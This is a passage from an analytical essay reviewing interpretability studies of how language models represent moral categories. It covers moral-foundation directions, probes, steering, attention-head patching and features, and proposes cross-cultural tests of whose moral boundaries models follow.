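To test the directions on ordinary writing, they took Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and scored each post by its projection vᵀh. They compared the scores of posts about a foundation with those of non-moral posts, using the *standardized Wasserstein distance*, W₁/σ. W₁ is the average distance the scores in one group have to move to match the other group's, and σ is the standard deviation within the groups. For example, suppose three care posts score 2, 3 and 4 and three non-moral posts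 score 1, 2 and 3. Each score has to move by 1, and the standard deviation in both groups is 1, so the standardized distance is 1.

In all seven base models, each of the five directions separated its matching posts from the non-moral ones, with distances between 0.16 and 0.71. Authority had the highest median distance (0.39) and loyalty the lowest (0.24). Yu and colleagues conclude that learning to predict text is enough to give a model separate directions for all five foundations.

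The separation is modest, however. In the median base model, a randomly chosen authority post scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral post about 61% of the time. For loyalty posts the figure is 56%, and chance would give 50%. These figures also come from the most favourable layer, the one with the largest distance among the layers where the scores differed in the expected direction. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the scores differed in the wrong direction in a third of all cases.

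The test also compares each foundation only with non-moral posts, so a model with a single direction for all moral content could pass for all five foundations. Researchers have to compare the foundations with one another to find out whether a model distinguishes them.

### Purity apart, loyalty and authority together

Yu and colleagues built directions for pairs of foundations, such as care against loyalty, and measured how far apart the two sets of posts fell. The table compares these distances with those expected from the theory's division of foundations into individualizing and binding groups.

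| What the theory predicts | What the models showed |
|---|---|
| Purity is near loyalty and authority | Purity was far from the other four foundations in 12 of 14 models |
| Fairness is nearer to care than to authority | Fairness was nearer to authority in 12 of 14 models |
| Loyalty is near authority | The two were close together in all 14 models |

In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the distance between purity and authority was 0.82, and between loyalty and authority only 0.07. Loyalty and authority were no more than 0.27 apart in any model. Fairness was nearer to care only in the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B.

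The models therefore seem to have three groups: care, purity, and a third that contains fairness, loyalty and authority. This differs from both the American pattern in Atari's questionnaire data and the single cluster he found in most other countries. But the comparison with people is loose, because questionnaires link two concerns if the same people hold both strongly, while the distances in a model depend on how similar the texts are. A model could put fairness near authority just because people write about cheating and disobedience in the same settings, such as schools and offices. Yu and colleagues suspect that rewarding compliance in post-training also brings the three closer together, but this can't be the whole explanation, since most of the base models already show the pattern.

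A distance of 0.07 means the posts about loyalty and those about authority had almost the same scores. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that models separate morality into "multiple, irreducible" dimensions, at least if there are supposed to be five.

### How directions can differ and still overlap

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used probes instead of averages. It covered three OLMo base models and six foundations, including liberty. For each foundation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 moral sentences, each with a neutral twin of similar length, structure and topic. A linear probe trained to tell the moral sentences from their twins has one weight for each number in the hidden state, so its weights also form a direction.

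All six probes were almost perfectly accurate, so Reblitz-Richardson compared their directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for directions at right angles. These are the cosines at layer 7 of the smallest model:

| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
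| Liberty | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Authority | | | | | 0.30 |

The average is 0.26. A small example shows what a cosine of this size means. Imagine hidden states with only three numbers, and these two directions:

- care = (0.5, 0.87, 0)
- purity = (0.5, 0, 0.87)

The directions share the first component, and each has another component of its own. Their cosine is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0 + 0 × 0.87 = 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees. A text with the hidden state (2, 3, 0) scores 3.6 on care and 1 on purity, which clearly marks it as a matter of care. A text with the hidden state (2, 0, 0) scores 1 on both, so we can't tell from the scores which kind of wrong it describes.

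Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes for six non-moral concepts, including past tense, plural number and grammatical correctness, again with a matched twin for every sentence. The average cosine between these probes was 0.013, so the method doesn't automatically produce overlap. But when six non-moral concepts were compared with one shared set of neutral sentences, the average rose to 0.53. Two directions can overlap just because the researcher subtracted the same thing from both. Matched twins avoid this problem, but they don't show whether the part that moral probes share represents morality or strong feeling.

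Both sides in the dispute over harm can cite this pattern as support. A pluralist can point to the separate components, which make up three-quarters of each direction's squared length in the example. Schein and Gray could reply that the shared component is perceived harm, and that the separate ones are just the subjects, such as sex or rank, in which people perceive it. Yu and colleagues present their results as support for pluralism, but to decide between the two views, researchers would have to test whether a text's score on the shared component rises with people's ratings of how harmful the act is.

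### Looking for the two larger groups

The cosines in the table do not reflect the division into individualizing and binding foundations. If we count liberty as individualizing, as Reblitz-Richardson does, the average cosine is 0.265 for two foundations in the same group and 0.260 for two in different groups.

The formal test could not have confirmed the theory even with perfect data, because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three. Even if the theory's division fitted best, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in ten, which is above the usual significance threshold of one in twenty. The theory's division never ranked higher than fourth at any layer of the smallest model. This is a reason to doubt that the model has a strong division of this kind, but the test could have missed a weak one.

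Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the six directions span five dimensions at every layer. Five is the maximum, because the calculation first subtracts the average of the six directions from each of them. The six remainders then add up to zero, so any five of them determine the sixth. The result only rules out a single direction for all moral content. It isn't evidence of rich structure, because six random directions would give the same result.

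Care and purity were grouped together most often, falling in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protection, of people in one case and of sacred things in the other. I find this less convincing than the pattern shared by the two studies. In the table and in most of Yu's models, loyalty is closest to authority, and fairness is closer to authority than to care. Care and purity have the lowest average cosines with the rest, so they may sometimes be grouped together because neither is close to the others. The differences are small, though, and when Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on resampled sentences, the new directions typically had a cosine of only about 0.8 with the old ones.

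### Other lists of values and harms

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) did find a trace of the two groups. It used Reddit posts to compute a direction for each of the six MFQ-2 foundations. With the difference-of-means method, the average cosine between directions was about 0.10 higher within the groups than between them, in both Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper gives no significance test for this difference. Its binding group includes proportionality, as in Atari's American data, which leaves only care and equality in the other group.

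This choice may explain part of the conflict with the results of Yu and colleagues, who treated fairness as one foundation. If texts about equality resemble texts about care, and texts about cheating and unearned rewards resemble texts about authority, then the position of fairness will depend on which texts a researcher labels as fairness.

Abootorabi and colleagues mainly used a different theory, psychologist Shalom Schwartz's, which places human values on a circle. Compatible values, such as caring for one's friends and concern for everyone's welfare, are neighbours, and conflicting ones, such as independence and conformity, are far apart. With 20 values, each step is 18 degrees, so the theory predicts a cosine for every pair, from 0.95 (cos 18°) for neighbours to −1 for opposites. The researchers compared the predicted cosines for all 190 pairs with those between a model's directions.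 The best method gave a rank correlation of 0.51 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B.

This is a riskier test than checking whether a model can separate a category from neutral text, because the circle could easily have failed to appear. But some of the agreement may come from the data. The directions came mostly from arguments that people had labelled with one or more values, and values that share arguments will have similar directions. When Abootorabi and colleagues gave priority to arguments with a single label, the correlation for the difference-of-means method fell from 0.46 to 0.32. Schwartz's list also covers what people want from life, including pleasure and success, so we can learn little from it about how a model groups wrongs.

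At the other extreme, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) found hardly any separation. For *Death by a Thousand Directions*, they trained probes for 55 kinds of harmful request, such as employment scams and data theft, on the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. At every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the probes' weight vectors. If those vectors were equally long, their average pairwise cosine would be about 0.95.

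Shah and colleagues' results don't establish that the model has only one category of harm. They compared all 55 kinds with the same sort of harmless request, and Reblitz-Richardson's experiment with shared neutral sentences shows how much overlap this can create. They also used only ten requests of each kind. When they removed a probe's direction from the hidden states and trained a new probe, the new probe was still highly accurate, so the first direction had not captured everything the model represents about that kind of harm.

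### What pretraining and post-training contribute

Reblitz-Richardson followed the six foundation directions through the first 36,000 steps of one model's pretraining. At the start, the probes' accuracy was at chance level and the average cosine between the directions was 0.06. By step 5,000, accuracy had reached 97% and the cosine had peaked at 0.34. The directions then drifted slightly apart, with the cosine slowly falling to 0.29, while accuracy stayed about the same. The model thus acquired the shared component within a few thousand steps, without being given any moral labels.

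Post-training then changes the arrangement, and the changes differ by developer. Yu and colleagues compared each base model with its post-trained version at the layer where the base model had separated a foundation best. The distance for care rose by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the distance for purity rose by 0.25 in Mistral. In Qwen2.5-7B, the distances for all five foundations fell, by between 0.09 and 0.34. In Llama-3.1-70B, no distance changed by more than 0.14. Post-training also made the Llama models more consistent, reducing the share of cases in which a direction pointed the wrong way from 33% to 4% in the 8B version and from 25% to 3% in the 70B version.

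Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rewires moral structure but does not create it. The claim that post-training does not create the structure is well supported, because the directions already work in the base models. The reported losses are less certain. A layer chosen because the base model did unusually well there will tend to look worse in any other model, even if post-training did no damage. The gains for Llama and Mistral are more credible because they appeared despite this bias.

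Abootorabi and colleagues also found weaker structure after post-training. In Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation between the difference-of-means directions and Schwartz's circle fell from 0.46 to 0.24. A post-trained model may therefore answer questions about values more fluently than its base version even though its hidden states follow Schwartz's theory less closely.

### Features and steering

A direction may combine several narrower concepts, so Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which were available for four of their models. For each foundation, they picked the ten features at each sampled layer whose directions were most similar to the foundation's direction, measured by cosine. They searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated these features most, and used GPT-5.1 to describe what the passages had in common. Five experts in the theory checked the descriptions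 and corrected about 8% of them.

Some of the features are more specific than the foundations. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, care has separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress, one of which responded to a passage about maggots eating a rabbit alive. Other features seem to have little to do with morality. Among those assigned to authority, one responded to expert-style answers to questions, including advice on clearing out clutter, and another to descriptions of management systems. The search found no confident match for loyalty, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the small number of documents.

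This search could hardly reveal unexpected categories, because the researchers selected features for their similarity to the five foundations, and GPT-5.1 had to choose among the same five or answer "none". A feature for sacrilege in Ben's sense, which covers both killing and insulting a parent, might not have been selected. If it had been, GPT-5.1 would probably have put it under care or authority.

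To test whether the directions affect what a model does, Yu and colleagues *steered* the models. They added a multiple of a direction to the hidden state,

h′ = h + αv,

and recorded the model's answers to the MFQ-2. The size of α ranged from −20% to +20% of the average length of a hidden state at that layer, in seven steps. If a care direction works as expected, the care score should rise steadily as α increases.

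The researchers counted a test as successful if, in at least one layer, the score rose with α, a straight line explained at least 90% of its variation, and the trend was statistically significant. Of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, all but care and authority in the post-trained Qwen3 model met this criterion. The effects were often small. Based on the slopes Yu and colleagues report, the strongest push raised Llama-3.1-8B's scores by about 0.08 points on the five-point scale before post-training and 0.28 after it. Steering with the ten features together usually had a larger effect than steering with the foundation's direction.

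These results show that the directions influence a model's answers, but the criterion is easier to meet than it sounds. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short range, and a model with dozens of layers has dozens of chances to pass. The criterion also covered only the scale matching each foundation, so a direction that raised all of a model's moral ratings would have passed for every foundation.

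In another experiment from the same study, Yu and colleagues pushed the models from authority toward care and gave them a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. In 64 of 84 comparisons, the answers moved as expected, toward concern for others and away from tradition and conformity. Only 4 of the 14 models also described their politics as more liberal.

Successful steering doesn't prove that a direction reflects how the model arranges concepts. Abootorabi and colleagues tested several methods that search only for a vector that makes the preferred answer more probable. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, one of these methods made the model choose the preferred answer 9.6 percentage points more often, close to the 11.7 points for the difference of means. But the angles between the method's vectors were not significantly related to Schwartz's circle.

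### Whose categories went in?

All the evidence for foundations inside models begins with texts already sorted into foundations. Psychologists wrote the original vignettes to fit the theory's definitions. GPT-5 mini then extended them under instructions that made the categories even purer. For vignettes about emotional harm, the instructions excluded physical harm, threats, authority roles, conflict between groups, relatives and close friends, so the son who stays away from his father's funeral could not have appeared among them. Yu and colleagues likewise kept only the Reddit posts that the labellers had confidently assigned to a single foundation.

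Yu and colleagues had experts review the labels on the new vignettes, and 39 participants rated the acts in the old and new vignettes as about equally wrong (3.45 and 3.31 out of 5). But the participants did not sort the vignettes into kinds. The vignettes also differ in ways unrelated to morality, such as length. Those about loyalty average 14.7 words and those about social norms 11.9, a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations, so the loyalty direction may partly reflect sentence length. The test on Reddit posts somewhat reduces this concern, since nobody wrote the posts to a pattern.

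A researcher could just as well write 200 vignettes for each of Ben's groups: sacrilege, taking what is not yours, and uncleanness. Probes would very likely separate these too, since Reblitz-Richardson's probes for tense and plural number were also perfectly accurate. Separability therefore shows that a model can distinguish the categories of Moral Foundations Theory, but not that it would sort wrongs that way if nobody had supplied the categories.

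Reblitz-Richardson tested this directly by using an algorithm to cluster the hidden states of the moral sentences without their labels, rather than training probes. The clusters' agreement with the foundations was at most 0.03 on a measure similar to the adjusted Rand index, barely above chance. But the clusters were weak, so the result does not show that the model uses some other moral scheme. A sentence's hidden state also contains information about its topic, grammar and style, and an algorithm without labels may group sentences by any of these.

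A second check took directions from 30 of the psychologists' original vignettes, five for each foundation, and compared them with the directions from the study's own sentences. If a direction for authority captures authority in general, the two versions should be similar. The cosines between directions for the same foundation were all positive but low, from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. Reblitz-Richardson considers this evidence that the directions belong to the model and not to one dataset. However, by the same method, directions for *different* foundations within the study's own sentences had an average cosine of 0.41, so the collection a direction came from mattered more than the foundation it was supposed to represent. Five vignettes are too few for a precise direction, and a larger sample might show better agreement.

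Real wrongs often involve more than one foundation. Reblitz-Richardson tested some mixed cases, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. On average, the directions for the two foundations in conflict accounted for about 12% of the squared length of a direction trained on such dilemmas, compared with 4% for foundations not involved in the dilemma. That is a small share, since the two matching directions together should account for much of the dilemma direction. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the remaining 88% represents the conflict itself, but acknowledges elsewhere that it may also reflect the difference between a brief story and a plain sentence.

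Both studies of the foundations used English texts, and Yu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same arrangement would appear in other languages. Farid and colleagues compared six languages and found different verdicts but similar reasoning, though they studied what models write, not the directions in their hidden states. A model could have separate directions for *xiao* and *zhong* when it reads Chinese, and a study that began with English vignettes about authority would average them into one.

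Researchers have found directions for five foundations, 20 values and 55 kinds of harmful request in versions of one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Each team chose its list beforehand and found directions for the categories on it, so success with one list is little reason to think that it fits the model better than the others.

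## Do models treat moral wrongs as a class of their own?

Researchers usually look for moral directions or features by comparing moral texts with neutral ones. This can't show that a model separates moral wrongs from other wrongs, because a sentence about theft is both more moral in topic and more negative than one about the weather. To test this, researchers have to compare theft with wrongs that are supposedly not moral, such as a rude remark or a foolish risk.

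### A moral direction in BERT

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues reported the first "moral direction" in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021). Using BERT, which Google released in 2018, they turned verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and computed a vector for each verb. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these vectors differed most. An action's moral score was its position along that direction, scaled so that killing people scored −1.

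The scores correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online. They also reflected context, since killing time scored 0.4. But greeting guests scored 0.7, having savings 0.2 and helping old people only 0.1, so the scale mixed manners, prudence and kindness. That is unsurprising, because people ask what they should do about manners and money as well as morals. Schramowski and colleagues called the score a rating of "normativity", or conformity to what society expects. They warned that BERT had learned mainly from English books and Wikipedia and might mirror English-speaking cultures.

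Later studies have related problems. The component shared by Reblitz-Richardson's six foundation directions might reflect strong feeling instead of morality. Reblitz-Richardson proposes checking this with emotional sentences unrelated to morality, but did not run that control. Yu and colleagues compared the foundations with breaches of social norms, but they took the boundary between moral and conventional wrongs from Turiel's theory instead of testing it.

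### Three readings of a "moral" component

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) designed an experiment to separate three possibilities. Suppose a component of a model affects whether the model continues "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". The component might respond to the moral content of the phrase, to any judgment of conduct (including judgments of manners or prudence), or just to the word "morally".

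They used 227 *minimal pairs* to tell these readings apart. Each pair is a better and a worse version of a short phrase, differing by one to three tokens.

| Kind of pair | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting or mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudential | 37 | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting or avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
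| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming or hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic (about evidence) | 24 | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain or severe drought |

The four kinds between moral and descriptive are the "other-norm" pairs. Each phrase appeared twice, followed once by "is morally" and once by "is" alone. Two sentences came before it each time, one calling a sunny day good and one calling a flat tire bad, to encourage the model to continue with a verdict.

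If a component responds to moral content, it should matter more for moral pairs than for other-norm pairs, whether or not the word "morally" is present. If it responds to norms in general, it should matter equally for both. If it responds to the word "morally", it should be active whenever the word is present, even after a phrase about a harvest, and have little effect otherwise.

### Swapping one head's output

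Liga and colleagues tested 14 openly available models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, seven base models and their post-trained versions, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They looked mainly at *attention heads*, the parts of each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. They measured a model's verdict by adding up the probabilities of 14 positive next words, such as "good" and "acceptable", and subtracting those of 14 negative ones.

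To find out which heads carry the verdict, they used *activation patching*. With the playground pair, it works like this (the numbers are invented):

1. The model reads the "comforting" version, and the researchers save the output of every head. The verdict score is 0.60.
2. The model reads the "mocking" version. The score is −0.30, so the gap between the versions is 0.90.
3. The model reads the "mocking" version again, but the researchers replace one head's output with the one they saved from the "comforting" version. The score rises to −0.24, so this head's effect is 0.06.

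They repeat the third step for every head, then divide each head's effect by the sum of all the effects, ignoring signs:

share of head h = |e_h| / Σ|e|

If the effects add up to 1.5, this head's share is 0.06 / 1.5, or 4%.

The division matters because raw effects are misleading. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on descriptive ones, so a researcher who made only that comparison could have labeled most of the heads moral. Averaged over all heads, effects on moral pairs were 2.25 times as large as on descriptive pairs, which had different wording and answer words, but only 1.03 times as large as on other-norm pairs in the same "is morally" format.

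### The same heads for morals and manners

An earlier search with 73 different moral pairs had picked out ten apparently moral heads in each model. Liga and colleagues tested these heads on the new pairs and divided their average share on moral pairs by their average share on other-norm pairs. A ratio of 1 means the heads contribute equally to both kinds of verdict.

| Moral pairs compared with | Ratio with "morally" | Ratio without it |
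|---|---|---|
| All other-norm pairs | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Prudential pairs | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| Etiquette pairs | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Aesthetic pairs | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| Epistemic pairs | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The heads therefore don't specialise in morality. They don't specialise in the word "morally" either, because without it they still had four to five times the share of ten random heads. Liga and colleagues also chose new heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. The ratios were 1.04 with the word and 0.99 without it, so the first search probably didn't miss a set of specifically moral heads.

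The heads' role also extends beyond norms. Their share was about a fifth larger for other-norm pairs than for descriptive ones, but the descriptive pairs were all about things. Liga and colleagues therefore added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Nobody's conduct is at issue in these pairs, yet without the word "morally" the heads' share was the same as for other-norm pairs. With the word, it was about halfway between the shares for other-norm pairs and pairs about things. The heads seem to belong to a general evaluation circuit that helps produce judgments of good and bad, whether or not someone has broken a norm.

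The models also depend on this circuit. Replacing the ten heads' outputs with their averages reduced the gap by 23% on moral pairs and 28% on other-norm pairs when "morally" was present. On 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a standard collection of moral test cases, it reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39%. Removing ten random heads took away 1 to 3%.

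The ETHICS result shows that the circuit matters for sentences the researchers did not write. It can't show whether the circuit is specifically moral, because all the scenarios are about morality. The models also still ranked most scenarios correctly after the circuit's heads were removed. A random acceptable scenario outscored a random unacceptable one 84 to 87% of the time, down from 89 to 93%, depending on the prompt. When models had to choose between two options labelled A and B, removing the heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets of heads in only 6 of the 14 models for moral pairs and 7 for other-norm pairs. The circuit may therefore be partly a mechanism for producing words like "good" and "wrong".

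### What the features follow

The sparse autoencoder features gave a different result. Liga and colleagues had 14 autoencoders for seven of the models, and in each they found features that seemed to separate moral from neutral prompts. These features were 70 to 99% as active on descriptive phrases ending in "is morally" as on moral ones. When "morally" was removed from the moral phrases, activity fell to between 1 and 33% of what it had been. The features responded about four-fifths as strongly to "ethically", half as strongly to "socially" and a third as strongly to "logically". So most of them respond to the last word of the prompt, especially a moral one. This is weaker evidence about the models than the head results, because the autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair.

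The word also affected which distinctions the features captured. With "morally" in the prompt, 12 of the 14 autoencoders had more features that separated moral pairs from other-norm pairs than features that separated the other norms from one another. Without it, only 3 did. When the prompt ended in "socially", the etiquette pairs stood out instead in 5 autoencoders. The counts are small, but they suggest that moral wrongs may look like a separate class partly because researchers ask about them in moral terms.

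### Knowing the category without using it much

The models can still identify which standard a phrase is about. Given five example sentences and then a prompt ending in "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the standard human annotators had chosen 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Without the examples, which introduced the category names, the figure was 54 to 76%.

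Topic recognition alone does not explain this result. Liga and colleagues wrote "twin" scenarios that differ only in who suffers the consequences, such as driving off without fastening a child's seatbelt or one's own. A classifier trained on the main pairs gave the higher moral score to the twin that endangers someone else about 90% of the time. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the models' own verdicts also separated the better and worse versions more strongly when others were at risk. No combination showed the reverse.

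To test whether this information affects verdicts, they removed, reversed or exchanged the direction associated with words for morality in eight of the smaller models. They had derived the direction from the words themselves, not from the pairs. When the prompt didn't include "morally", these changes usually reduced the gap on moral pairs by 2 to 8%. In seven of the models, the gap on other-norm pairs fell by less or not at all. The models therefore represent moral wrongs as a class, but the class has only a small influence on whether they call something good or bad.

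### Is the moral direction moral?

Liga and colleagues also computed directions from the worse versions of pairs to the better ones, once for moral pairs and once for other-norm pairs. The cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.72 to 0.94. Adding a direction computed from other-norm pairs changed moral, other-norm and descriptive verdicts alike in all 14 models. A researcher who had used only moral examples could easily have concluded that a direction like this was specific to morality.

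This probably describes what Schramowski and colleagues found in BERT, though that is an inference from later models, since nobody has run the new experiment on BERT. The direction they identified predicted people's approval of actions, and they used it to make another model's text less toxic. But "moral" is too narrow a name for a scale on which greeting guests scores higher than helping old people.

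The foundation directions are less affected, because a model can have one general direction for good and bad and several others for kinds of wrong. The component that Reblitz-Richardson's directions share is more doubtful, since it may be that general direction. Yu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by subtracting breaches of social norms, but their directions then depend on which breaches count as merely social.

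### Whose boundary did the pairs use?

The minimal pairs have the same limitation. Liga and colleagues wrote moral pairs about harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty, but none about purity, and they counted etiquette as non-moral. Five annotators checked the pairs without knowing the intended categories, but their instructions defined a moral difference as one about effects on other people and listed etiquette as a separate standard. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four annotators identified the intended kind of standard.

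This procedure makes the pairs clear examples of the researchers' categories, but it doesn't test whether the annotators would have drawn the same boundary themselves. All five were non-native speakers of English, but more varied annotators would not solve the problem if they received the same definitions. A student in Beijing could follow the instructions and put loud talk on a bus under etiquette, even though most of Buchtel's Beijing students called loud talk in public immoral.

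Counting the etiquette pairs as moral would change the result for the heads very little. If the heads' average share on the original moral pairs is set to 1, their share on etiquette pairs is 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, when the prompt includes "morally". The enlarged moral group then averages 1.01 and the remaining other-norm pairs 0.96, a ratio of about 1.05. Without "morally", the same calculation gives a ratio of 0.94. These figures are rough because they treat averages over 14 models as if they came from one, but they suggest that the general circuit does not depend on whether etiquette counts as moral.

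### Sorting the pairs in Beijing or Bhubaneswar

A cross-cultural version would need new pairs and annotators who sort them without being given definitions. The Chinese set could pair spitting onto the pavement with spitting into a handkerchief, and neglecting one's parents with visiting them. A Hindu set could pair a widow who eats fish with one who eats lentils, and a son who has his hair cut the day after his father's death with one who has it cut the day before. Annotators in Beijing could say which of the worse acts are *bu daode*, and researchers could give the models every pair in both English and Chinese.

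One of the original rules would leave only pairs on which a model's scores already matched the annotators' judgments. Liga and colleagues analysed a pair for a given model only if the model scored the better version at least 0.02 higher than the worse one. If a model didn't rate a widow eating fish as wrong, the pair would be dropped. Researchers should therefore report how many pairs each model loses, since a model that doesn't rate an act as wrong can't show how it would classify that wrong.

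I think the heads' ratio would most likely stay near 1 however people sorted the pairs, which would strengthen the case for a general evaluation circuit. That result would not favour either culture's boundary, because such a circuit would treat all wrongs alike. If the ratio rose well above 1 only with the Chinese sorting, the heads would be responding to a distinction that the original categories had hidden.

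The category directions would be more informative. Researchers could derive one direction from English words for morality and another from *bu daode* and related words, then remove each in turn. If removing the English direction changed verdicts on harm but not on spitting in both languages, and removing the Chinese one had no specific effect, the model would be using an English boundary even when it read Chinese. If each direction affected verdicts only in its own language, the boundary would change with the language. If both affected verdicts in both languages, the model would have access to two boundaries, and the experiment would not show which one it normally uses.

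The effects would probably be small, and differences in topic and seriousness could look like a moral boundary, so the researchers would also need to try random groupings of the same pairs. Killing would be a useful test because most of the Beijing students called it wrong but not "immoral". A direction that affected verdicts on spitting but not on killing would be very unlikely to represent seriousness or harm.

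Annotators for the Hindu version might not agree on a boundary between moral and other wrongs. Levine and colleagues found that Hindu participants' answers about which judgments were moral formed no clear groups. If the annotators in Bhubaneswar disagreed as much, the four-out-of-five rule would discard most of the pairs. A model that still separated moral wrongs sharply in Hindi would then be making a distinction that those annotators had not agreed on.

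## How could one tell whose categories a model follows?

Anthropologists can study how people classify things without giving them the categories. They ask people to list examples, label them and sort them into piles, then look for groups in the combined answers. A researcher could give a language model the same tasks, but as of December 2026 no published study seems to have compared a model's own sorting of wrongs with the sortings of people from several cultures. The nearest precedent is a work on grammar, *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), which compared how models and people sort sentences in English, German, Italian and Spanish.

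### Listing and labelling

Free listing comes first because it supplies the acts, as it supplied the 26 acts that Buchtel and colleagues used. A researcher can ask a model to complete that study's unfinished sentence about an immoral person in several hundred separate conversations, sort the answers into the study's categories, and correlate the category frequencies with those from each city.

The main risk is that the model gives nearly the same answer every time. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Baidu's Ernie 4.5 had to imagine being a person and rate how often it would ideally feel various emotions. When the questions were in English, it gave calm, positive emotions the highest possible score in all 100 runs. A model that behaved like this in free listing would produce the same list in every run. Asking for ten acts instead of one would show more of what it associates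 with the word "immoral".

For the second task, the model labels each act "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". Suppose that over many runs it calls killing immoral 80% of the time and spitting in the street 15% of the time. The Western figures are 81% and 11%, and those for Beijing students are 42% and 70%. The model's average distance from each group is then:

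- Westerners: (|80 − 81| + |15 − 11|) / 2 = 2.5 points
- Beijing students: (|80 − 42| + |15 − 70|) / 2 = 46.5 points

The model looks thoroughly Western on these two acts, but I picked them for their contrast. The two human groups differ by 49 points on them, compared with an average of 26 points across all 26 acts.

Even with all 26 acts, average distance can mislead. The table gives the distances for two more invented models. The first calls every act immoral half the time. The second always gives the same answer about a given act, and calls it immoral only if most of the Westerners did.

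| Respondent | Distance from Westerners | From Hong Kong students | From Beijing students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western students | 0 | 14 | 26 |
| Model that answers at random | 25 | 18 | 17 |
| Model that follows the Western majority | 25 | 35 | 46 |

The random model appears closest to Beijing, although it makes no distinctions. The second model agrees with the Western majority about every act but is still as far from the Westerners as the Beijing students are, because its answers don't vary as the Westerners' do. Correlations across the acts avoid both mistakes. The second model's labels correlate at about 0.93 with the Western percentages and 0.27 with the Beijing ones, while the random model doesn't correlate with any group because its percentages are all the same.

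### How much do the answers move?

A model's labels may also depend on the format of the question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. People's answers can depend on format too, so the fairest comparison would give people and models the same versions of each question.

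The options offered can also affect a model's answers. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in 11 countries. It answered "no preference" for every pair of countries when it had that option, but ranked some countries above others when it didn't. In the labelling task, a model that tends to avoid strong statements could similarly choose "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word". It would then resemble the Beijing students on killing and the Westerners on spitting, without sharing either group's idea of immorality. Researchers should therefore also run a version with only two labels, "immoral" and "not immoral", and check whether the model still resembles the same culture.

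The order of the acts may also affect the result. Buchtel's participants all saw them in the same order, apparently with killing first and spitting near the end. Some runs should use that order to match what the participants saw, and others should shuffle the acts to test for an effect.

Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can make the answers less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" instead of the survey's "How important is God", because one model had refused the original. The new wording made this the least reliable of their ten questions, and restoring the original moved it to sixth place. They also found that Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer about abortion and homosexuality under all 30 versions of the prompt. Such refusals belong in the results as a separate outcome. If researchers drop the refused questions, the model will seem to have no distinctive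 position on the topics that divide cultures most.

How the program picks its words can matter more than any of this. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* compared small models with World Values Survey respondents by the average squared difference between their answers. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and the program picked words partly at random, as it does in normal use, the model's answers were fairly close to Americans', with a difference of 0.022 (Americans and Britons differ by 0.009). When the program always took the most probable next word, the difference was 0.188, larger than the 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. The study recommends random sampling with dozens of runs.

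To decide whether an act can tell cultures apart despite this instability, a researcher can adapt the noise-to-signal ratio that Nguyen and Ahmad use:

ratio = (σ_sampling + σ_wording) / σ_culture

The two terms on top are the standard deviations of the model's answers across repeated runs and across rewordings. Nguyen and Ahmad's σ_culture is the spread between *models*, which is suited to testing whether models differ from one another. The spread between human groups is more useful for finding out whose categories a model follows.

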